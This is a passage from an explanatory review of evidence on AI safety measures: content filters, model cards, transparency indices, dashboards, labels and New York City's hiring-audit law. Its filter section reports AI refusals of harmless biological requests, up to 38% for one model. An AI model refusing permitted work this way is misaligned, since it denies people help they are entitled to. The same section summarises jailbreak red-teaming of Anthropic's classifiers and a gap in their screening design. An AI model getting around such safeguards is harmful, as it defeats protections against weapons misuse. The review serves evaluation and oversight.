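Filters' accuracy also varies by language. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) compared the Singapore government's filter with commercial ones. On one local benchmark, OpenAI's filter had an F1 of 64 in Singlish, the local mixture of English and other languages, and only 7 in Tamil. The government's filter scored 88 and 67. Most of the researchers work for the agency that built it, so this is another favourable result from a product's own developer. Google's filter scored 73 in Tamil, which suggests that commercial products can handle the language. The government's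 filter scored lower than Amazon's on two of four general English benchmarks.

### A child-safety filter in three languages

Weak performance outside English isn't inevitable. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a filter for platforms with young users, in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. ImproveIT Solutions, a company engaged by Tuteliq, commissioned and funded the study. Tuteliq provided free access to the product and could correct factual errors in the manuscript, but had no editorial control. The paper calls the filter "a fast-growing product with rapid, versioned and traceable releases", but also reports some serious weaknesses.

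Language models wrote 2,332 test cases about six kinds of harm, including romance scams, bullying and recruiting people to launder money. Most of the harmless cases were designed to resemble harmful ones. In English, the filter flagged 89% of the harmful cases and 1.3% of the harmless ones. It flagged 93% of the harmful cases in Ukrainian and 98% in Surzhyk, though only 95 cases were in Surzhyk.

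Even these low false-positive rates would produce many false alarms. In the three categories where the filter flagged any harmless English messages, only 18% to 36% of flags would be correct if 1% of messages were harmful. The filter might do better on ordinary traffic, because most harmless messages look nothing like a scam.

The filter's recall depended on who wrote the message. It flagged 95% of messages from perpetrators and 90% of those from victims describing current harm, but only 64% of reports from third parties. A child who writes that classmates are bullying a friend may therefore get no response. The main tests didn't use Tuteliq's special settings for such reports, so a platform that relies on bystanders' reports would need to test those settings before trusting the filter.

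Some misses came from the last step, where the system turns a score into a recommended action. In the English gambling cases, every harmful case scored higher than every harmless one, yet the system recommended no action on 14% of the harmful ones. The vendor could fix that without improving the model. Repeating the whole test twice changed the decision in 3.2% of cases, so a borderline message might pass one day and not the next.

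The main reason for caution is that no human wrote any of the test messages. Recall was 94% on cases written by Anthropic's Claude and 90% on those by Google's Gemini, but 68% on a set by Alibaba's Qwen, which had only 28 harmful cases. Still, the drop suggests that the filter might also do worse on messages from real teenagers. Tuzhykov had planned a set written by humans but ran out of time.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

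The strongest evidence that guardrails can work comes from a vendor's tests of its own product, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. These filters mainly detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples written by a language model, which follows a list of allowed and forbidden content called a constitution.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test of the company's filters against 10,000 machine-written *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The share that succeeded fell from 86% without the filters to 4.4% with them, so the filters stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, too small a change to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Running the model with the filters took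 23.7% more computing power.

Human attackers were harder to stop. In a week-long public trial with cash prizes, 339 participants got past the guardrail on at least one of eight questions, four did so on all eight, and one found a *universal* jailbreak, a single approach that worked on every question. No one had found a universal jailbreak for an earlier prototype in more than 3,000 hours of attempts, but that prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

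*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor to these filters. A check that uses very little computing power reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, which reads the question and answer together. During a month of running in the background on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. In about 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computing power used.

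The fall in computing cost is impressive, but the other improvements are less certain. Anthropic says that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. However, Cunningham and colleagues found that their own version of the older system refused only 0.073% of queries on real traffic, which would make the drop about a third.

The evidence on attacks is also weak. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older system and one in 198,000 attempts on the new one. At the older system's rate, they would have found about four in the new one. If the new system were no better, a count that low would still occur by chance about 12% of the time.

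Base rates affect this filter too. Suppose one query in 100,000 is a serious attempt to get help with a weapon. A million queries would then contain ten such attempts, but the filter would flag 500, so at least 98% of its flags would be wrong. That may be acceptable for stopping a catastrophe, since the filter would wrongly flag fewer than one query in 2,000.

But the mistakes may fall mostly on a few professions. Cunningham and colleagues note that the low-compute check on its own flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did. An outside study, *BioFirewall* (2026), found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 38% of harmless biological sequences, compared with 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and none for Claude Haiku 4.5. The study's figures don't separate refusals by a filter from refusals by the model itself. Either way, a biologist could have harmless requests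 refused much more often than the average for all users suggests.

Using a low-compute first check also carries a risk. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processors for AI, points out that the stronger classifier examines only what the first check flags. Anything the first check misses is therefore not checked again.

The British and American governments' AI testing bodies and the research organisation FAR.AI have examined some versions of the system, but the figures above come from Anthropic's own programme. For an intermediate version, that programme found no single jailbreak that got the system to answer every question in nearly full detail, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks after substantial effort. Whether testing finds such a jailbreak therefore depends partly on who does it. Determined users still get past filters, and Anthropic says that no AI system on the market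 has perfectly robust defences.

### What the tests leave out

Apart from Anthropic's count of refusals, these results come from messages that testers wrote, generated or collected in advance. A deployer's customers may ask different things. Hu and colleagues deliberately included more harmful conversations than a real service would see, and warn that their rates don't estimate what happens in normal use. A deployer could get a good estimate of the false-positive rate by labeling a random sample of its own messages. Recall would be much harder to measure, because if one message in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about ten harmful messages.

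A filter can also score well overall and still miss particular kinds of harm. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested general-purpose models as moderators. On one set of real chatbot conversations, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 99% of the messages originally labelled unsafe. It caught 16% of the relevant messages when asked only about harmful intent, and 29% when asked about usable detail. The labels for these narrower questions came from another model's scores, and people checked a sample of them, so the exact figures are uncertain.

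Laboratory tests also don't measure what users do after the filter makes its decision. Someone looking for dangerous instructions may try another chatbot, but the test still counts the block as a success. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which people whose posts a platform wrongly removed began to censor themselves or withdrew. Others leave because a platform fails to protect them from abuse, and the platform may then record less abuse even though its filter failed.

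Some harm shows only across many messages, and filters can miss it even when given the whole conversation. Tuteliq's filter, for example, caught only 59% of cases of "love bombing", in which a manipulator overwhelms someone with affection. In tests that gave filters whole conversations, Tuzhykov found lower recall for conversations (88%) than for single messages (93%), while Kang and colleagues found that guardrails did better on conversations.

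## User experiments and content reviews of model cards and dashboards

Unlike guardrails, model cards and dashboards can reduce harm only if someone reads them and acts on them. Researchers have mostly studied what these documents contain. The experiments on how people use them are small, and none of the experiments below measured harm.

### What a model card is for

Nine researchers, eight of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018). They worried that people discovered systematic errors in AI models only after the models were in use. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. The researchers compared this to car safety, where testers started using female crash dummies only after studies showed that women were more likely than men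 to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed that a document of one or two pages accompany every model. It would list the model's intended uses and the uses to avoid, such as analysing colour photographs with a model that only works on black-and-white ones. Most importantly, it would report performance separately for different groups of people, because an average can hide a serious fault. For example, a face recognition system that is right 98% of the time for 90% of its users and 68% of the time for the other 10% has an overall accuracy of 95%.

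For the card to protect that last tenth, the developer has to measure accuracy by group and publish the result. The deployer then has to read the card, understand what 68% means for its customers, and change its decision, perhaps by picking another model or adding a human check. If each of these five steps independently had a 70% chance of happening, the card would change the decision about 17% of the time.

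A developer that expects to publish the 68% may also fix the model first, as it might before an audit. Studies of readers would not measure this benefit.

### What developers write

Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, calls the description on a model's page a "model card". *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the site as it stood in October 2022. About 43% of its 74,970 models had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

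| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2% | 9% |

Developers wrote most often about how they built the model and much less often about where it fails. When they reported test results, they tended to give one figure for the whole test set, a practice that model cards were meant to replace.

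Cards for popular models were longer and more complete. Large organisations have both more users and more time to write, so this doesn't show that a good card makes a model popular. The journal version of the survey, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*, found that organisations documented limitations more thoroughly than individuals did, and that sections on limitations became rarer between 2020 and 2022. An influx of hobbyists could explain some of that decline, even if established developers wrote as carefully as before.

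About 85% of the sections on environmental impact came from software that builds a model and writes part of its card automatically. This takes little effort and works well for anything the software can record by itself, such as carbon emissions. But the software can't detect how people plan to use the model, for example if a hospital plans to use it on children.

Counts of this kind depend heavily on definitions. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of a sample of 100 Hugging Face cards, while Liang and colleagues detected an evaluation section in only 15% of cards. The two reviews used different samples and methods, and neither figure reliably estimates how many developers report adequate tests. The later review also found technical details much more often than information about how to interpret a model's decisions, which was missing from over 80% of cards.

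Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, read 132 documents from Hugging Face, companies and the code-sharing site GitHub instead of searching them for keywords, and answered 22 yes-or-no questions about each. Only 32% of the documents described when people should not use the model, and 35% discussed bias or ethics. Fewer than 10% described how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem, or supported their statements about ethics with measurements.

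The label "model card" made little difference on its own to how much a document covered. Hugging Face model cards covered about as much as ordinary GitHub project descriptions that never mentioned model cards. Companies, and developers who had chosen the format themselves, did better on several questions, including which uses to avoid.

A "yes" could still reflect very little information. One company's discussion of ethics was a single sentence saying it had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data. By contrast, NVIDIA's card for a model that detects people in images warned that the model may fail on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, on objects more than 20% hidden, and in poor light. A shop planning to use the model in a dim car park could act on the warning about light.

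### Scores for companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition of an index that scores companies on what they disclose about their main general-purpose models, with one point for each of 100 indicators.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
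| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports by the companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Companies' reports, or the researchers' own search |

The drop from 58 to 41 partly reflects differences between the two editions. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several harder to satisfy. They also added four low-scoring companies: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without those four, the 2025 average would be about 49, roughly halving the drop.

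Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell 29 points and Mistral's fell 37. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

The 2024 edition is the best evidence here that outside pressure can produce disclosure. After the researchers asked for reports, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which accounts for most of the 21-point rise in the average score. But disclosure was voluntary, and the later drop in participation suggests the pressure was weak. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one. In 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle.

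A high score doesn't mean a product is safe. IBM scored 95 because it disclosed a great deal, and a company could earn the same score by disclosing alarming facts. A company with a low score may run excellent tests and keep them private. The index is more useful for showing what outsiders can't check. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders can't tell how much of a good test score comes from memorised answers. Companies also disclosed very little about how people use their models and what happens as a result, and evidence about outcomes would have to come from that information.

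Developers disclose even less about AI agents. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They found no information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%), compared with about 8% of the other entries. They found safety evaluations of the agent itself for four of the 30.

The last finding matters because nearly all the agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A deployer may wrongly assume that a thorough system card for the model also covers the agent. A model that safely answers questions about refunds could still send the wrong customer's money when another company connects it to a payment system. Staufer and colleagues recorded only information about the agents, so a blank doesn't mean that nobody had tested the underlying model. The agent's developer may also have run tests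 in private. The researchers gave the 30 developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four sent substantive comments.

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), which describes the first edition, had already found ample information about what agents could do but little about managing their risks. The second edition covers fewer agents in more depth and uses different criteria, so the two editions' figures can't be used to measure a trend.

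### Late cards and long cards

A model card published after launch can't help the first customers decide whether to use the model. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that the model wasn't a frontier model (one of the most capable). xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a card in August.

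In 2026, Free Systems' *Model Cards* contained 28 cards from nine developers, including all three of these, dated between April 2025 and September 2026. A collection of published cards can't show which models never got one, or how many customers had already signed up when a card appeared.

The cards that do appear have become very long. Workroom Productions (2026), a software testing consultancy, counted six pages of assessment in the June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 and more than 200 in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. Free Systems reports that the GPT-6 Astra card is 28,000 words long, which would take almost two hours to read at 250 words a minute. Mitchell and colleagues had hoped that people affected by a model could use its card to seek a remedy, but few of those people will have two hours and the technical background to read one.

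Long cards can still help the public when specialists read them closely. For example, the Norwegian research institute Simula published *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The analysts assessed how transparent and verifiable the documentation was but did not test the models. A deployer can learn from such a review which of a developer's statements outsiders could check, though someone still has to check them.

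### Do engineers notice more?

A *datasheet* documents a dataset, as a model card documents a model. *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) tested whether a datasheet helps engineers notice ethical problems. Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers and students a troubling assignment, in which a chain of jewellery shops wanted to recognise repeat thieves on camera and eventually predict "suspicious behavior". They received 171 photographs of faces, of which about 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet, which acknowledged that the people in the photographs were mostly white and male.

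Participants spoke their thoughts aloud for about 25 minutes while they planned the project. Seven of the 11 with a datasheet raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one. If the datasheet had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Ten of the 11 opened the datasheet, which is an encouraging sign that people will read one, though these participants knew they were being watched.

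One participant read the whole datasheet but at first dismissed much of it, joking about not caring whether the photographs could identify anyone. Several paragraphs of background did not change the participant's mind. Then the participant read a short, specific admission that nobody had analysed the project's effects on the people pictured, said "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable," and began to think beyond the technical task. The datasheet's existence partly reassured another participant, who took it as a sign that somebody had already discussed the concerns but still went on to read it critically.

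Boyd's follow-up interviews suggest a simpler alternative. Boyd began by asking about the participants' plans and ended by asking directly whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues. Eight people had not mentioned one before that last question, and seven of them did when asked. Most participants apparently knew enough to see a problem but hadn't thought it was part of the job. A manager who asks about such issues at every project meeting might achieve as much as a datasheet. Some people may have thought of a problem only because Boyd asked, but asking would still be useful to a manager.

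Noticing a problem doesn't ensure a good decision. One participant without a datasheet planned to fix the lack of dark-skinned faces by automatically darkening the skin in the existing photographs. Another, who had a datasheet, thought the shops should tolerate more false alarms to miss fewer thieves, while others worried about what the police might do to an innocent shopper. Boyd couldn't compare the two groups' choices because too few participants made decisions without prompting. The study took place in July 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so both groups were probably more alert than usual to racial bias.

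### Can prompts improve the documents?

Better writing tools might help if developers leave out the important sections. Bhat and colleagues built DocML, an add-on for data scientists' coding software. It shows the standard sections of a model card beside the code, explains what belongs in each, links to good examples and warns about empty sections. Sixteen people with experience of building models worked on a flawed model card, eight with the tool and eight without. The researchers had told both groups about the model card format.

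Three of the eight people with DocML added information about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, and none of the eight without it did. The result is promising but weak, because if those three would have written about ethics anyway, there was a one in ten chance that they would all be in the DocML group.

The researchers had also planted three errors in the card, where it contradicted the code. DocML lets users jump from a section of the card to the matching code, and seven of the eight people with the tool used this feature. Yet the eight corrected just nine of a possible 24 errors, and the group without the tool corrected ten. So the tool may have led people to cover more subjects, but it didn't make the card more accurate. A deployer could be worse off with a fuller card if it looks more trustworthy and contains the same mistakes. Participants had about 20 minutes for each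 task and were new to the tool, so longer use might give better results.

### Cards and downloads

Liang and colleagues tested whether cards affect what people do outside a laboratory, using 42 popular Hugging Face models with little or no documentation. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for them, which averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The team added the cards in two batches in November 2022 and compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models that received no card.

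In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, almost the same as the 2.4% rise among the comparison models. In the second batch, of 16 models, they rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 48%), while downloads of the comparison models didn't change significantly. The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving hid an effect in the first batch. But the holiday fell on November 24, within three weeks of both uploads, so it doesn't explain why the batches differed. With so few models, one or two that became popular that month could have produced much of the increase in the second batch. The journal version doesn't mention the trial in its abstract and reports it among the supplementary figures.

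Even a clear rise in downloads would be poor evidence about safety. If a card warns that a model is unsuitable for medical advice and 50 clinics therefore decide not to use it, downloads fall even though the card has worked as intended. If 50 clinics instead adopt the model because the page looks professional, and skip the warning, downloads and risk both rise.

Hugging Face could run a more informative trial with the same method. It could add a prominent warning about one unsuitable use to a random half of a few hundred models, then search public projects for that use six months later. If the warning made no difference, this kind of documentation would probably need enforcement, such as a contract that forbids the use.

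### Dashboards and toolkits

A dashboard avoids some of the problems of a written card because it can show current figures and send alerts, but its users still have to understand the display. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists using two tools that chart how much each input, such as age or education, contributes to a model's prediction. The researchers had planted common faults in the data, for example by filling in missing ages with the average age.

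The charts contained clues to these faults, but many participants trusted the tools too much. Some made up plausible explanations for strange patterns instead of suspecting the data, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some trusted a tool partly because it was publicly available and popular. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which had developed one of the tools, so they had no obvious incentive to find this. If trained data scientists misread such charts, a compliance officer who sees a simplified version on a dashboard may well misread it too.

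Fairness toolkits are free or commercial software that compares a model's results for different groups. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, watched practitioners work with two of them. The practitioners wanted help applying general measures to their own field and explaining the results to non-technical colleagues. A toolkit can calculate in a second that a lender rejects more women than men, but the software offered little help with the slower work of deciding whether the difference is unjustified and persuading the head of lending to change the rule.

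For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed practitioners and catalogued several hundred audit tools. They found many tools for evaluating a system against a standard, but much less support for discovering harms that nobody had thought to measure or for making a company respond to audit findings. A dashboard whose indicators are all green shows only that the chosen measures are within their limits.

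Some of those measures are unsuitable in the first place. *Risky Analysis* (2023), by the World Privacy Forum, an American non-profit, reviewed guidance and software from governments and international bodies. Several of these tools recommended or included methods that researchers had criticised. One was SHAP, which was also the basis of one of the two tools that Kaur and colleagues tested. Another was the American *four-fifths rule*, a rough screen for hiring discrimination that flags a group if its selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate.

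Software can apply this rule to almost any decision, including kinds the rule wasn't designed for. Suppose a bank approves loans for 50% of men and 41% of women. The ratio is 82%, so a dashboard using the rule would show no problem. But if 10,000 women applied and were just as creditworthy as the men, about 900 would have missed out on a loan. A ratio below 80% can also have an innocent explanation, so the bank needs to look at the individual decisions in either case.

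If a vendor advertises that its governance platform halves the time customers take to finish reports, the claim is only about paperwork, even if it is accurate. Records of what staff did after an alert would be more useful evidence. A customer could secretly introduce a harmless fault into test copies of a system, give only some teams the dashboard, and compare how long teams with and without it take to find and fix the fault. If the dashboard cut that time from three weeks to two days, the result would be good evidence that it reduces harm, at least from faults of that type.

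### Labels and trust

A certification label takes much less effort to read than a model card or dashboard. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) combined interviews with a survey of potential users. The researchers found that a label increased people's trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, especially for high-stakes uses. Interviewees thought a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection but would do less for worries about how well the AI performs.

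This may be evidence that labels increase sales, but whether they also reduce harm depends on which systems carry them. Suppose a label leads 20,000 more people to use a medical chatbot instead of their usual source of advice, which seriously misleads one person in 200. If the chatbot misleads one in 500, 60 fewer people are misled. If it misleads one in 100, 100 more are. Trust rises by the same amount in both cases, so a survey of trust can't distinguish them.

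Labels that track quality can help people choose, as Erlei and colleagues found when they attached accuracy labels to simulated AI systems. A survey about a single label can't show whether real certifiers give it to the right products. This is more worrying given the difference between the low-stakes and high-stakes results, since people seem to rely on a label most when a mistake would hurt them most. Users may also take a label earned for good data protection as a sign that the medical advice is sound.

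## New York City's mandatory audits of hiring software

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to make companies commission independent audits of commercial AI systems. Its Local Law 144 applies to software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and few have published an audit. This makes the law a weaker test of whether audits reduce harm than it first appeared, when a legal duty seemed likely to bring in careless companies as well as careful ones.

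### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in these decisions. According to the law firm DLA Piper's guide, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), software meets that definition if the employer relies only on its output, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached by other means.

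Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties. Suppose both give its score 40% of the weight when they choose whom to hire. The first gives the other 60% to an interview, so the law doesn't apply. The second splits the 60% evenly between an interview and a written test, so the software's score is the biggest single factor and the law applies.

An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor examine it every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor can't have a financial stake in the tool or the employer. Vendors have no duties under the law, partly because many are outside the city's jurisdiction. Candidates may ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer must provide one only if another law requires it.

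Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant. A single violation that lasted a year could cost at most $547,500.

The audit has no pass mark. If an employer's software advances half of its white applicants and a tenth of its Black applicants, the employer complies with Local Law 144 as long as it publishes those figures. It may well be breaking other laws against discrimination, but other agencies enforce those. The city was counting on publicity to let job seekers avoid employers with biased tools, which would push employers and vendors towards fairer tools.

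### How auditors measure bias

The main figure in each audit is the *impact ratio*. The auditor calculates each group's *selection rate*, the share of its applicants whom the software moves forward, then divides it by the highest rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the impact ratio for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Auditors must report ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

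A ratio below 0.8 fails the four-fifths rule, a rough screen for hiring discrimination that some AI governance tools also include. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against employment discrimination, calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

Auditors can calculate the ratio only for applicants who state their sex and race, and many don't. Suppose another 50 people apply without stating their sex, and ten of them advance. The auditor leaves them out, so the published ratio is still 0.8. The true ratio depends on who they were:

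| The 50 applicants of unstated sex | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 50% | 33% | 0.67 |
| Half women, half men, with five of each advancing | 44% | 36% | 0.82 |
| All men | 40% | 40% | 1.00 |

The software clearly breaches the four-fifths rule in the first case and selects men and women at the same rate in the last, but the employer would publish the same ratio in both. However, the law requires the summary to state how many applicants the auditor left out.

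### Who published an audit

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether a job seeker could find these reports. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers, many of which had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and found 18 reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York, 14 had posted a report.

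The 95% of employers without a report didn't necessarily break the law. Some might not use hiring software, or might give its output too little weight for the law to apply. Others might have ignored the law, or paid for an audit and kept it private. Outsiders can't distinguish these cases, a situation Wright and colleagues call *null compliance*.

The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. One said that it used such tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, didn't use them for jobs in New York. This is the clearest case in the study of an employer changing how it hires because of the law. Whether applicants benefited depends on what the employer did instead. Recruiters reading applications themselves may be more biased than the software, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them.

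Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but employers have a reason to hide low ones. The EEOC and rejected applicants can use a low ratio as evidence in a discrimination case, which could cost the employer far more than a fine for failing to publish. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the study began, although it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

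The law should have removed self-selection, but employers could still decide that the law didn't apply to them, and those that did an audit could withhold a bad result with little risk that anyone would notice.

### What the audits measured

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues ran a larger search for *Auditing the Audits*, spending hundreds of hours over 18 months looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which has called for stronger audits.

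In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding of nine low ratios in 386, because one report often contains dozens of ratios. All the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex. Some may be due to chance, since a few decisions can greatly change the ratio for a small group. Still, some employers did publish results that could embarrass them.

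The good results are harder to interpret because 83% of the audits were missing some applicants' race or sex. In several, far more applicants had missing information than complete information. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could be if all the applicants with missing information belonged to the group in question. Under that assumption, which they acknowledge is a worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28%.

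Auditors may also pool data from different jobs and employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit with little or none of its own data. For example, reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to include results from the same analyses. A job seeker who reads such a report learns something about the tool but may learn nothing about how that employer uses it.

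Pooling results from different jobs can hide bias completely. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. For a warehouse job, the software advances 60 Black applicants and 40 white applicants. For a finance job, it advances 30 Black applicants and 50 white applicants. Combined, 90 of 200 people in each group advance, so the ratio of the Black selection rate to the white rate is 1. For the finance job alone, that ratio is 0.6.

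Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed about four million applications to 156 employers, all screened by the vendor pymetrics, which had no power to edit or veto the research. Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But among individual jobs with enough data, 10.6% had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. Those jobs received about 26% of Black applicants' applications.

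Earlier research averaged across all the positions a vendor screens for, according to Sarah Bana, one of the researchers (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). American discrimination law applies to each job separately, so an audit that pools jobs can reassure an employer that is breaking the law in hiring for one of them. This study has a missing-data problem too, since about 60% of applicants did not state their race.

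Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law permits *test data* when there is too little real data for a statistically sound result, and 16% of the reports used it. In one case, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Random scores don't differ systematically between groups, so in a large sample their impact ratios will be close to 1, however biased the software is.

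Finally, the required measure often doesn't match how employers use the software. For tools that score applicants, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above it. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is only 0.25, and an audit that fully complies with the law could miss this.

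Some companies nevertheless drew the kind of sweeping conclusions that critics of audit washing have in mind. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit didn't seem to report how many applicants were in each group. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when data on most applicants' race or sex was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

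### The auditors' view

Better auditors could have fixed only some of these problems. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. The interviewees reported great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. The law requires the employer to obtain an audit, but the vendor usually controls the software and much of the information about it.

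The interviewees also disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Some auditors wanted to help clients reduce bias, for example by advising on a model's design, but the law requires only a report from them. An auditor who finds a ratio of 0.5 cannot make the employer act on it.

Groves and colleagues conclude that the law failed to create an effective system of audits. They blame its reliance on publicity and lobbying by industry, which narrowed the definition of a covered tool so much that most companies considered their tools exempt. Some of the researchers had commented on the draft rules for civil society groups, so they weren't neutral. The interviews took place in the law's first six months, when everyone was still working out what it meant. But later evidence on publication and enforcement supports much of the criticism.

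### Two complaints in two years

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and has relied mainly on complaints. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources to enforce it. Mayuga said the department hadn't received many complaints and would continue with "an education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

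In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a critical review of the department's first two years of enforcement. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, is the fullest summary. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells audits of hiring software and would gain from tougher enforcement.

The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations in the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Nobody had fully investigated these potential violations, and one company could account for several, but the difference still suggests that the city's reviewers missed a lot. The reviewers had not used the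 department's formal procedure or consulted the city's technology office.

The department had taken the 32 names from lists of companies that researchers knew had published an audit. Its check couldn't catch companies that failed to publish a required audit, which may be the more common violation.

The Comptroller's staff also tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general helpline. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls never reached the department. One caller was advised to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. According to Hoodline (2026), a local news site, the department received only two complaints about these tools during the period under review.

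Such a low number is a poor measure of how many employers break the law. An applicant who gets no notice has good reason to complain but may never learn that software was involved. Even applicants who know about the software usually can't tell how much weight the employer gave it.

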